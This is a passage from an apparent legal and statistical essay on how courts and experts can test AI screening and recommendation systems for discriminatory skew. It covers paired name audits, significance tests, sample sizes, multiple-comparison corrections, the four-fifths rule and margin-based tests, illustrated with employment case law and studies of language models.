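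Nghiem and colleagues looked for differences at the extremes in nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models, all old by current standards. Each summary had three factual sentences and a final one assessing the applicant's fit for the job. The researchers gave each résumé eight names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. On average, the name hardly affected the length or tone of the summaries, but in a small share of cases it substantially changed the final sentence. For example, when the same application for a chief executive job carried an Asian woman's name, one model credited the applicant with "the ability to direct staff", while under a Black man's name it simply listed "staff management" among the qualifications.

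The researchers then had two of the four models score applicants out of 10 from the final sentence alone. The highest and lowest scores for the same applicant under the eight names differed by at least two points in 14 per cent of cases with one model and 21 per cent with the other. When the models scored the original résumés, the figures were 5 and 8 per cent.

This finding helps claimants less than it may seem to. Scores based on the original résumés consistently favoured some groups, but scores based on the final sentence moved in both directions, with no group consistently losing. Someone might still be rejected under her own name and accepted under another. But in 72 to 88 per cent of the cases where changing the name caused an unusually large shift in the final sentence, repeating the request under the same name also caused one. Most of these applicants were unlucky because the system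 was erratic, and discrimination law offers them little help.

An expert should measure both the average score of each group and how many of its members pass the employer's actual cut-off. A difference at the cut-off that always disadvantages the same group can support a claim even when the averages match. If the disadvantaged group varies from case to case, the better complaint is that the system is unreliable.

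### Recommendations without a right answer

Hiring data include a group of applicants to count. But if an assistant recommends one hotel in 60 per cent of conversations, there may be no obvious number to compare that with. Equal shares for all hotels would be a poor baseline because some hotels are better than others.

A claimant might compare the assistant with a rival company's. This is inexpensive and needs no cooperation from the company being sued, but models differ for many innocent reasons. Young and Matthews gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, the same descriptions of patients in pain. The white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 per cent of responses, depending on the configuration, yet none of the 1,386 comparisons between patients of different races or sexes was significant after correction. A claimant who used one of these models as the baseline for another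 could therefore find a large difference that had nothing to do with the patient's race or sex. Rivals can also share the same fault. All three models that Chu and Hou tested preferred the real skincare brand to the invented ones, so comparing them with each other would not have revealed the favouritism.

For a claim about hidden sponsorship, the best baseline is the same model without the incentive. An expert can delete the instruction to favour a sponsor, send the same requests again and attribute the difference to the instruction. If the model already prefers a famous brand, that preference is in both sets of answers and cancels out. The expert can also keep the instruction and change which company it names, as Wu and colleagues did when they drew the sponsoring airlines at random. Both tests require access to the system prompt, which usually requires discovery. They also fail if the developer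 trained the preference into the model, because there is no instruction to remove or change. An earlier version of the model might serve as the baseline instead, but it will differ in other ways too.

Removing the incentive shows how much it changed the system's advice, not whether customers got bad advice. Independent experts could judge that if they agree with one another. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a set of test cases for AI decisions, reports 92 per cent expert agreement with its labels in lending, 88 per cent in hiring and only 67 per cent in medical triage. The clinician who reviewed the triage cases objected to some of the questions, because triage decides who goes first and doesn't turn anyone away. If experts dispute a third of the supposedly correct answers, a court can't treat a modest departure from those answers as a skew. A court doesn't need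 a panel when one option is plainly worse, such as a flight that costs twice as much for a similar schedule.

Experts may never agree on a neutral answer to a political question, but an auditor can still test whether the assistant applies the same standard to both sides. For example, the auditor can ask it to criticise matched proposals from two parties and count how often it refuses for each party. This resembles a paired audit, and the difficulty, as with the résumés, is showing that the two proposals differ only in the party that made them.

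## Testing a skew and collecting enough cases

Once the court has settled on a baseline, an expert has to work out whether chance could explain the difference between the AI's behaviour and that baseline. The calculation depends on whether she is comparing one group against a known rate, two separate groups against each other, or matched pairs of cases.

### Tests for one group, two groups and pairs

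The *binomial test* compares a count with a known rate. In 1968 the paediatrician Benjamin Spock stood trial for conspiring to help young men resist the Vietnam draft. Only 102 of the 350 people on his jury panel were women. Kaye and Stern ask how likely that would be if half the eligible population were women and officials had picked the panel at random. When each of n people has probability p of being a woman, the probability of exactly x women is

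n! / (x! × (n − x)!) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x).

The expert adds up these probabilities for every result at least as far from the expected 175 as 102 is. The total is about 4 in a quadrillion. With large numbers she can take the shortcut that worked for the coin and for Hazelwood's teachers, and count standard deviations (z):

z = (x − n × p) / √(n × p × (1 − p)).

The jury panel was 73 women short and the standard deviation is 9.35, so the shortfall is 7.8 standard deviations.

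The *two-proportion z test* is for two groups whose rates both come from data. In *Waisome v. Port Authority of New York and New Jersey* (1991), 455 of 508 white police officers passed a written test for promotion to sergeant (89.6 per cent), compared with 50 of 64 Black officers (78.1 per cent). The formula is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and p is the pass rate of both groups together, here 88.3 per cent. The gap of 11.4 points comes to 2.68 standard deviations. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, so data on another 500 white officers would hardly have helped.

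*McNemar's test* is for pairs, such as one résumé sent under two names. If both versions get the same answer, the pair doesn't show which name does better, so the test leaves it out. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the first name succeeds, and c the number in which only the second does. If the name makes no difference, these disagreements should split evenly, like tosses of a fair coin, and

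z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

An expert can also choose whether to count extreme results in one direction or both. For the coin that landed heads 532 times in 1,000, the p-value is 2.3 per cent if she counts only an excess of heads and 4.6 per cent if she also counts an equal excess of tails. Kaye and Stern think the choice matters little as long as she discloses it. With language models she should normally count both directions, because it is hard to predict which group a model will favour.

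### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 language models to screen invented applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the United States. For each job they wrote four pairs of profiles. Both profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. The model saw one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 complete pairs.

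The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, said yes to 91 per cent of applicants. It gave both names the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the applicant with the white-coded name, and in 443 only the one with the Black-coded name. So

z = (953 − 443) / √(953 + 443) = 510 / 37.4,

or about 13.6 standard deviations, which rules out chance for all practical purposes. The gap in acceptance rates is 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. That is somewhat larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large US companies.

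Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-coded names over white-coded ones, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. The results for sex are similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that companies changed how they train models to behave, first overcorrecting and then approaching neutrality. That is plausible, but the study includes only one model from 2023, too few to establish that models of that period generally favoured white applicants. Its results still show that a claimant needs test results for the model the employer used. An expert who tested GPT-3.5-turbo would be wrong about GPT-5.4-mini, whose gap was 0.14 points in the other direction and well within the range expected by chance.

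### How many cases are enough

Before collecting data, the expert should decide what size of gap she wants to be able to find. By convention researchers aim for 80 per cent power, which means accepting a one-in-five chance of missing a gap of that size. For two separate groups of equal size, the number needed in each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 is the number of standard deviations for the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 is the number for 80 per cent power. If the model accepts about half of all applicants, each p × (1 − p) is about 0.25. To detect a gap of 2.12 points, the expert needs 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0212², or about 8,700 applicants per group.

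For pairs, the number is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / g²,

where d is the share of pairs that disagree and g is the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo disagreed with itself in 5.8 per cent of pairs, so she needs 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0212², or about 1,000 pairs.

Pairing helps because applicants differ in ways unrelated to the question. If the expert compares two separate groups, one may happen to contain stronger résumés, and it takes thousands of applicants for such differences to even out. In a pair, the same résumé appears under both names, so a weak résumé that is rejected under both adds no noise.

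But comparing 8,700 with 1,000 exaggerates the benefit of pairing, because the first figure assumes a model that accepts half of all applicants, and GPT-3.5-turbo accepted nine in ten. Rates near 0 or 100 per cent vary less by chance, so two separate groups would need only about 2,900 applicants each. Pairing therefore cuts the sample needed by about two thirds here. It would save nothing if the model answered at random, because its answers to the two halves of a pair would then be no more alike than its answers to two unrelated applicants.

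| Design | To detect 2.12 points | To detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, half accepted | 8,700 per group | 39,000 per group |
| Separate groups, 91 per cent accepted | 2,900 per group | 13,000 per group |
| Pairs, 5.8 per cent disagree | 1,000 pairs | 4,600 pairs |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many cases. Someone who can query the model can usually generate that many. A claimant who relies on an employer's records is limited to the people who actually applied. Each of them applied under one name, so she has to use the formula for separate groups. She usually won't have enough cases to detect a gap of one point unless the employer is very large or she can combine records from several employers.

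The same arithmetic helps a court judge a company's clean audit. *AgentFairBench* used matched sets, each presenting the same case under different identities. It reports that twelve sets, each run twice, gave a 33 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in the scores, conventionally called a medium effect. With fifty sets, the chance rose to 97 per cent. A lawyer cross-examining on a clean audit should therefore first ask what size of skew the audit could have detected.

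### What courts do with small samples

Courts are wary of small samples. In *Stout v. Potter* (2002), six female and 32 male postal inspectors applied for promotion. Two of the women (33 per cent) and 13 of the men (41 per cent) got interviews. The federal appeals court for the West Coast rejected the women's disparate impact claim and thought the sample was probably too small to produce a statistically significant result. Judge Beezer wrote that "liability cannot turn on such statistical caprice": under one way of counting the two rounds of interviews, one more interview would have raised the women's rate from 64 per cent of the men's rate to slightly above it.

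The court was right about the sample, which was too small for any outcome to show a significant disadvantage to the women at the 5 per cent level. Suppose all 15 interviews had gone to men and none to the six women. By an exact calculation, picking 15 names at random would produce a result at least that improbable, in either direction, about 6 per cent of the time. The statistics therefore couldn't support the women's case or show that the process was fair.

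Kaye and Stern write that small samples can be useful, because exact tests work with any number of cases and a very lopsided result can be significant even when there are few. They warn, however, that small samples often miss real differences and make the test's assumptions harder to check.

Some judges also ask whether a few different outcomes would change the conclusion. The trial judge in *Waisome* pointed out that the gap in pass rates would not have been significant if two more Black officers had passed, and the appeals court agreed that this counted against the claim. With those two extra passes, the formula above gives 1.98 standard deviations instead of 2.68, which is just below the courts' round figure of two but just above the 1.96 that corresponds to 5 per cent.

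This reasoning is a weak test of chance because the standard deviation already allows for a few candidates passing or failing by luck. Subtracting two failures and testing again counts that luck twice. The reasoning makes more sense as a rough measure of how much the disparity mattered, which is mainly how the appeals court used it.

The same case shows how a serious disparity can go undetected. Among officers who went through the examination process, 14 per cent of the white candidates became sergeants, compared with 5 of the 63 Black candidates (7.9 per cent). The difference was only 1.34 standard deviations, and the trial judge found no disparate impact in promotions. Yet if those had been the true rates, a test on groups of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about one time in four.

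Courts can get more data about an AI system than they could about the decision-makers in these cases. Nobody could ask the postal service's panel to screen another thousand inspectors, but an expert with access to a screening model can run it on as many applications as she likes. If an employer has had only 38 applicants, the court could accept tests of the same model on a larger set of similar applications. It would then need the employer's own records mainly to confirm that the employer used the model in the same way.

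### When a thousand answers are worth a hundred

All of these formulas assume that the cases are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the others. An expert can easily break this assumption by sending the same request many times. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on auditing which brands language models recommend, points out that repeated queries to one version of a model provide less information than the same number of independent observations.

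How much less depends on how similar the repeated answers are. If an expert has N answers in total, with m answers to each case, and the correlation between answers to the same case is r, the effective sample size for estimating an average is about

N / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) had eight popular AI services score the same résumés three times each. For most of the models, the agreement between repeats was between 0.75 and 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the expert sends 100 résumés ten times each to a model with a correlation of 0.8 between repeats, she gets 1,000 answers, but they carry about as much information as 122 answers about different résumés. If she enters 1,000 in the formula, she will understate the standard deviation by a factor of almost three and may report a skew where there is only noise.

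The remedy is to treat related cases as one *cluster*. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, repeatedly draws whole clusters at random from the data and measures how much the result changes between draws. Gao and colleagues used this method because each job posting contributed four pairs and might affect all four in the same way. They made 2,000 draws, each of 6,006 postings chosen at random with repeats allowed.

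Accounting for clustering by job posting made almost no difference. With clustering, the 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is 1.82 to 2.43 points. Treating all 24,024 pairs as independent gives the same interval to two decimal places. The posting probably affected whether an applicant got through but not which name did better, and the comparison within each pair had already removed the first effect. Clustering would matter more if only some employers' advertisements triggered the bias.

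Repeats still show how a model treats one particular résumé, which is what an individual claimant wants to know, but they are a poor guide to résumés the expert hasn't tried. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, draws a similar distinction between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the wider range of questions that the set represents. It recommends statistical models that separate variation between questions from variation between runs. In court, the expert should say whether her margin of error covers only the cases she tested or all the applicants the system will judge. For a claim about a practice, it should usually cover all the applicants, and a limited budget is then best spent on more résumés rather than more repeats.

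### Testing many things at once

When there is no skew, a test at the 5 per cent level still has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm. With 14 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51 per cent. The same problem arises when a company tests one system every month.

The simplest answer is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. For 14 models, each result needs a p-value below 0.36 per cent, which corresponds to about 2.9 standard deviations. In Gao and colleagues' study, ten of the race results were significant before this correction and eight were significant after it. The two that lost significance were for Grok-4.1-fast, with a p-value of 1.9 per cent, and Gemini-2.5-flash, with 4.1 per cent, and both had gaps of 0.4 points or less.

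A more lenient method, Benjamini-Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among the results reported as significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a different threshold. Grok's is the ninth smallest of the 14 and has to be below 9/14 of 5 per cent, or 3.2 per cent, so it passes. Gemini's is the tenth and has to be below 3.6 per cent, so it fails. Whether Grok counts as biased therefore depends on which correction the expert prefers. Webster chose Bonferroni because Benjamini-Hochberg tolerates some false alarms, which seems wrong when each finding is an accusation. That is a good reason in a lawsuit, but a regulator deciding which of 100 systems to investigate further could reasonably use the lenient method, since a false alarm at that stage only creates some extra work.

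In litigation it may be unclear how many tests to count. Suppose a rejected white applicant sues an employer that uses Grok-4.1-fast and none of the other 13 models. If the applicant's expert tested only Grok because the employer used it, she made one comparison and needs no correction. But if a law firm tested all 14 models and then looked for an employer that used one with a significant result, the correction should apply, even though the figures are identical. A judge can only tell these situations apart by asking how the expert came to run the test.

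Such a dispute arose in *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works*, a case mainly about whether employees over 50 can bring an impact claim of their own. A car-window maker laid off about 100 salaried employees in 2009, and several men over 50 sued for age discrimination. Their expert compared older with younger staff at several age cut-offs. According to Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, the results for people over 45, over 50 and over 55 were between 2.15 and 2.46 standard deviations. The company's expert said that because there were five age groups, each result needed a p-value below 1 per cent, or about 2.6 standard deviations. None reached that threshold. The trial judge called the analysis "data-snooping" and excluded it.

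The federal appeals court in Philadelphia set that exclusion aside in 2017. It held that a missing correction may make an expert's findings less persuasive but doesn't automatically make them inadmissible. A large enough flaw could still justify exclusion, and the court sent the question back to the trial judge.

Both experts overstated their case. The employees' expert likened his results to a study repeated on different samples. But everyone over 55 is also over 50 and over 45, so the three results partly count the same layoffs and would tend to be high or low together. The overlap also made the Bonferroni correction too strict, because five overlapping tests produce fewer false alarms than five separate ones. A single test of whether the risk of dismissal rose with age would have avoided this dispute, and the employees' expert said he had also run an analysis of that kind.

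Corrections don't work well when nobody knows how many patterns the expert looked at. An expert who has to search can instead divide the data, look for suspicious patterns in one part and test them in the other. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tested this method on records of a language model's mistakes, shuffled so that any pattern found would be false. In one setting, the search reported at least one pattern in 22.6 per cent of the shuffled datasets. Checking the patterns on data that the search hadn't used reduced this to 8.4 per cent.

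Correcting for many tests also requires more data, but the amount needed grows much more slowly than the number of tests. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which testing one hypothesis with 80 per cent power takes 144 judgments, and the strict threshold for 135 hypotheses raises that to 412. For GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points, correcting for 14 models raises the requirement from about 1,000 pairs to 1,800. A party that can run its own tests therefore has little excuse for skipping the correction.

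### The Tibet figure again

In CrowdStrike's most quoted result, DeepSeek-R1 gave 68 vulnerable answers out of 250 (27.2 per cent) for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The baseline rate of 19 per cent would give an expected 47.5. The standard deviation is √(250 × 0.19 × 0.81), or 6.2, so the excess of 20.5 is about 3.3 standard deviations. Chance would produce a result that far from the baseline about once in 1,000 attempts, which is strong evidence for a single planned test.

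However, it was one of 120 possible comparisons. With a Bonferroni correction for that many, a result needs a deviation of about 3.5 standard deviations to be significant, and this one falls slightly short. Even if no phrase had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-ten chance that at least one configuration would deviate this much.

The figure of 3.3 also depends on several simplifications:

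- It treats the 19 per cent as exact. CrowdStrike doesn't report how many answers lie behind it. If there were only 250, the two-proportion test applies and the result drops to about 2.2 standard deviations.
- It assumes that all 250 requests produced code. The model refused many requests that mentioned Falun Gong, and any refusals for Tibet would change the count.
- It treats the 250 answers as independent, although they come from 50 tasks.

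The last of these could push the result either way. Some tasks are much harder to code securely than others, but both versions of the prompt used the same tasks, so this difference largely cancels out. The simple formula therefore probably understates the evidence that the phrase mattered for these 50 tasks. If the question is whether the phrase matters for programming in general, the evidence depends on how consistently it made the code less secure from one task to the next. An expert would calculate the change for each task and treat the study as having 50 observations. CrowdStrike hasn't published the results by task.

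The other phrases make chance a less convincing explanation. CrowdStrike reports significantly less secure code for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, three of the eight places, groups and disputes that it combined with other phrases. If none of the eight had any effect, the probability that three or more would appear significantly worse at the 5 per cent level is less than one in 1,000. That figure is too favourable to CrowdStrike because all the comparisons share one baseline, and if the baseline rate of 19 per cent was low by chance, every phrase would look worse. It is also unclear which test CrowdStrike used and whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

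CrowdStrike ran the same prompts on a smaller model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, and reports similar and often more extreme results. The smaller model's answers are a new sample, so a fluke in the first set would be unlikely to reappear in them, but a real tendency could easily pass to the smaller model during training. The Tibet figure alone is not quite enough to rule out chance, but together with the other results it makes a real effect likely.

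A court could get firmer evidence, because DeepSeek-R1 is free to download and either side could run a new test. If the test were planned in advance and covered only the Tibet phrase, there would be no need to correct for multiple comparisons. If the true rates are 19 per cent without the phrase and 27.2 per cent with it, about 410 answers of each kind would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A fairer test would compare the Tibet phrase with an industrial control system that has no stated location, for which earlier reports gave a rate of 22.8 per cent. Because that difference is smaller, the test would need about 1,500 answers on each side, preferably from 1,500 different tasks.

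## How large a skew must be

An expert who can query a model can keep adding cases until almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose changing the name on a résumé shifts a screening model's acceptance rate by 0.1 percentage points, and the two versions get different answers in 5.8 per cent of pairs, as with GPT-3.5-turbo. Testing about 455,000 pairs would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that shift. At a tenth of a cent per request, the test would cost about $900.

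Few models will treat two groups exactly alike, because a language model calculates its answer from every word in the request, and a different name usually shifts the probabilities at least slightly. If statistical significance alone were enough, the outcome would depend more on the size of the test than on the size of the skew. A claimant with a modest budget could run a test large enough to produce the required evidence against almost any company that screens people with a language model, while a company that tested the same model on a few hundred résumés would probably find nothing.

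Courts faced this problem long before AI. They call a difference *practically significant* if it is large enough to matter, and they disagree about whether a claimant has to show practical significance.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical threshold for disparate impact is the *four-fifths rule* in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 20 per cent of white applicants and 14 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio is 70 per cent, which is below the threshold.

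A significance test does not measure how large a disparity is, and the four-fifths rule does not account for chance. If an employer tosses a fair coin for each applicant in two groups of 20, there is a 46 per cent chance that one group's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's, even though the employer treats both groups identically. With a million applicants in each group, chance hardly matters, but the employer could select 60 per cent of one group and 48 per cent of the other without breaching the rule. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) criticises fixed thresholds in AI audits because they raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones.

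Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can still count if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. AI researchers often leave out these qualifications. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) argues that machine-learning papers give the rule far too much weight, although the EEOC calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

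The EEOC has proposed to withdraw these Guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Other agencies could keep using them. In its June opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel criticised the Guidelines mainly for what they require of employers who want to justify a test, and didn't discuss the 80 per cent figure.

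### Hair tests in Boston

From 1999 the Boston Police Department tested its officers' hair for drugs every year. Over eight years, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine (1.3 per cent), compared with 30 of 10,885 tests on white officers and cadets (just under 0.3 per cent). Ten Black plaintiffs, most of whom had lost their jobs, denied using cocaine. They argued that the test produced false positives for hair types common among Black people, which the department disputed.

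More than 97 per cent of Black officers and cadets passed every year, so the department easily met the four-fifths rule. But the difference in pass rates over the eight years was 7.14 standard deviations. That figure may be too high, because many of the same people took the test each year, but the department didn't develop this objection in time. The trial judge ruled for the department, partly because a gap of one percentage point lacked practical significance.

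The federal appeals court in Boston reversed that part of the ruling. Judge Kayatta's opinion in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) held that a claimant can make a prima facie case with a statistically significant disparity of any size. He saw good reasons to consider size, including that a tiny disparity is unlikely to reveal hidden intent. But he knew of no accepted way to measure practical significance, so requiring it would leave judges to rely on instinct and make the results unpredictable.

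He didn't think the four-fifths rule could fill the gap. A police department that dismissed 90 of its 500 Black officers and none of its 1,200 white ones would comply with the rule, because 82 per cent of the Black officers would keep their jobs, compared with 100 per cent of the white officers. Comparing dismissal rates instead would flag this department, but also one that dismissed a single Black officer and nobody else.

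Kayatta expected other parts of the law to filter out trivial claims. Proving a small disparity takes a large sample, which claimants often can't get. If the employer shows that it needs the practice, the claimant must show that an alternative would have a smaller impact, which is hard when the impact is already small. If the employer can't show a need, he saw no reason to "retain it merely because the number of people harmed is small."

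That question is hard to answer, but the court's reasoning applies less well to a language model than to a hair test, because AI weakens both filters. A claimant with access to a screening model can generate the large sample herself. She can also run a rival model on the same applications and show that its gap is slightly smaller.

### Courts that require more

In *Frazier v. Garrison I.S.D.* (1993), the federal appeals court for Texas dismissed a gap of 4.5 percentage points as too small when about 95 per cent of candidates passed. It relied on its decision in *Moore v. Southwestern Bell* (1979), where it had found 7.1 points insufficient. Both gaps are several times larger than Boston's. In *Waisome*, the case about promotion to sergeant, the New York appeals court rejected a statistically significant gap in written test results partly because it was "of limited magnitude". The pass rate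 for Black officers was 87 per cent of the rate for white officers.

Tobia (2017), in *Disparate Statistics*, reports a count in which six of the federal appeals courts consider practical significance, three reject it and three have no clear precedent. He warns that the count may exaggerate the disagreement, because judges use "practical significance" for two different questions. Sometimes they ask whether a disparity is big enough to matter legally, and sometimes whether the figures show a real disparity at all. He calls the first a *magnitude inquiry* and the second a *confidence inquiry*. The dispute is about magnitude, since everybody accepts that courts should ask about confidence.

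Eissenstat (2016), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, argues that *Jones* was wrong. She worries that companies will have to spend heavily on checking for tiny deviations, and that judges who can choose between tests will choose the one that supports the outcome they prefer. She proposes a uniform 10 per cent rule. A known threshold would help employers, but 10 per cent would excuse both the Boston hair test and GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12-point gap.

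### Size at each stage of a case

Tobia thinks the size of a disparity should matter only when the employer defends the practice. He argues that Congress wanted to remove every unnecessary barrier, so a claimant should be able to open a case with a disparity of any size. By the same logic, she should be able to win with an alternative that reduces the disparity by any amount. But an employer that wants to keep a practice with a disparate impact should have to show that the practice is relevant enough to the job to justify the harm.

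His point about the defence is especially useful for AI, because large samples help employers too. Suppose an employer has performance records for 100,000 workers, and their screening scores have a correlation of 0.01 with later performance. That is more than three standard deviations from zero, yet the scores explain only one ten-thousandth of the variation in performance. If a court won't treat a trivial gap as discrimination, it shouldn't accept so weak a correlation as a business necessity, though the correlation might be enough under the looser standard that the Office of Legal Counsel favours.

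His argument about the opening of the case is less convincing for AI. When an employer drops a pointless diploma requirement, the disparity it caused disappears. But replacing one language model with another may only exchange one small gap for a different one, perhaps against a different group. If every gap counted, the employer could face a new claim after each replacement.

### The same skew under different measures

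Suppose a screening tool handles a million applicants from each of two groups, and selects 60 per cent of one and 57.9 per cent of the other, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The company's lawyer will cite the ratio of the selection rates, which is 96.5 per cent and easily satisfies the four-fifths rule. The claimant's lawyer will point out that 21,000 more people would have been selected if the tool had selected both groups at the higher rate.

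The table compares this tool with the Boston hair tests and two of Kayatta's imaginary police departments. One is the department that dismisses 90 Black officers. The other gives a pay rise to 12 of its 1,200 white officers and 3 of its 500 Black ones.

| Case | Gap in points | Ratio of success rates | Ratio of failure rates | Extra bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston hair tests | 1.0 | 99% | 4.7 | 43 positive tests |
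| Dismissals | 18 | 82% | No white officer dismissed | 90 dismissals |
| Pay rises | 0.4 | 60% | 1.004 | 2 missed pay rises |
| Screening tool | 2.1 | 96.5% | 1.05 | 21,000 rejections |

The four-fifths rule flags only the pay rises, where two people lose out. The ratio also depends on which outcome the expert counts. In Boston, Black officers were 99 per cent as likely as white officers to pass, but nearly five times as likely to fail.

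The gap in percentage points is usually the best starting measure, because it is the same whether the expert counts successes or failures. Multiplying it by the number of applicants gives the number of people affected. The gap works badly as a measure when success is rare. If an employer hires 2 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another, the gap is only one point, but members of the second group have half the chance of getting a job. For very selective decisions, a court should also look at the ratio of success rates.

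The number of people affected is a poor measure by itself. It grows with the size of the business and with the period the expert chooses, so a large employer with a negligible gap could look worse than a small one that rejects every Black applicant.

### Testing against a margin

An expert can test whether the gap exceeds a margin set in advance, rather than whether it differs from zero. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes such a test for AI systems. The expert starts by assuming that the true disparity lies between zero and the tolerated amount, and finds a violation only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. Murphy and Jacobs, whom Tobia cites, had already suggested minimum-effect tests for employment cases in 2012.

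The calculation needs only one change:

z = (gap − margin) / standard deviation of the gap.

For GPT-3.5-turbo, the gap was 2.12 points across 24,024 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.155 points. If the margin is one point, z is (2.12 − 1) / 0.155, or about 7.2, so the claimant still passes easily.

Suppose another model has a gap of 0.61 points, with the same number of pairs and the same rate of disagreement. That gap is highly significant, at 3.9 standard deviations from zero, but the claim fails because the gap is below the margin. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.91 points, so the test gives good evidence that the true gap is below one point, which is a stronger result than failing to find a violation.

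A company can use the same method to show that its system complies, which it can never do by testing against zero. Gao and colleagues report a 95 per cent interval for GPT-5.4-mini that runs from 0.48 points in favour of Black-coded names to 0.21 points in favour of white-coded ones. The whole interval lies within one point of zero. A company that had tested only a few hundred pairs would have a much wider interval and couldn't make that argument.

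A measured gap that exceeds the margin and differs significantly from zero is not enough. Suppose an audit reports a gap of 1.2 points with an interval from 0.4 to 2.0. This result meets both conditions, but the true gap could easily be below the one-point margin. Verdicts this close to the margin are also fragile. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) checked whether pass-or-fail fairness verdicts survived a change in the numerical settings used to run a model. Of the 17 verdicts whose interval included the margin, 6 changed, compared with none of the 43 whose interval excluded it. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the researchers made the comparison after seeing their results and most of the changes came from simple models trained on tables of data.

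A claimant might object that requiring the whole interval to exceed the margin is stricter than the civil standard. Without other evidence, a measured gap of 1.2 points suggests that the true gap is more likely than not above a one-point margin. The objection is fair if she has only an employer's old records, and a court might then accept an interval that falls partly below the margin. If either side can query the model, running more cases is better than relaxing the requirement.

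The number of extra cases needed is manageable unless the true gap is very close to the margin. An expert needs about 3,600 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that a gap of 2.12 points exceeds one point, compared with about 1,000 to show that it exceeds zero. If the true gap is 1.1 points, she needs about 455,000 pairs to have the same chance of showing that it exceeds one point.

### Who should set the margin

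A legislature, or a regulator with the power to make binding rules, is better placed to choose the margin than a judge or the parties' experts. It could consult widely, publish the figure in advance and set different margins for different decisions. As Kayatta pointed out, a small increase in deaths matters more than the same increase in mild side effects, and dismissal matters more than one part of a promotion test. The parties' experts shouldn't choose the margin, because each could pick a figure that produces the result their side wants. A judge could choose one before seeing the results, but different judges would choose differently, and companies would learn the limit only after somebody sued them.

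The EEOC can't set a margin for Title VII, because Congress never gave it the power to issue binding rules under that statute. Congress or the states would have to act. Until then, a margin would be hard to impose on claimants in courts that follow *Jones*. Courts that already require practical significance could adopt one now, and it would be more predictable than deciding case by case whether a gap such as 4.5 points is trivial.

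The margin should probably be lower for a paired audit of names than for a disparity in employers' records. An employer may have a good reason to use a feature that happens to disadvantage one group, but it has no good reason to respond to a name. A margin in a name audit mainly allows for imperfections in the test, such as names that also suggest age or social class.

Whether the margin should shrink as a system reaches more people is harder to decide. Under a one-point margin, a tool with a gap of 0.61 points would be acceptable even if it screened a million applicants from the disadvantaged group and wrongly rejected 6,100 of them. Fixing a model costs roughly the same however many people it screens, so it is reasonable to expect more care from a company whose model is widely used. Wide use also makes bias harder to escape. Someone rejected by a biased manager can apply elsewhere, but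 that helps less if other employers use the same model.

On the other hand, each applicant loses the same 0.61 points of opportunity whether the tool screens a thousand people or a million. Allowing a popular model only 0.1 points could also backfire if the law set no limit for human recruiters, because employers might return to the more biased method. In an experiment at large US companies, recruiters favoured white-coded names by well over one point.

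The margin should therefore shrink as the number of people a system reaches grows, but not below what comparable systems can achieve on the same test. GPT-5.4-mini's results suggest that half a point is realistic for screening entry-level applicants by name, although they come from a single study of invented applicants. That number should include everyone the same model screens, whichever employer uses it. Otherwise, 500 employers with 2,000 applicants each could together do as much harm as one employer with a million, yet each would get the lenient margin meant for small users.

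## Linking a skew to a system and a company

Counting everyone a model screens, across all the employers that use it, may reveal a large skew but not who should be held liable for it. The claimant has to trace the skew to a particular practice, then show that the defendant is legally responsible for that practice. AI complicates both steps because one company usually builds the model and another decides how to use it.

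### Identifying the practice
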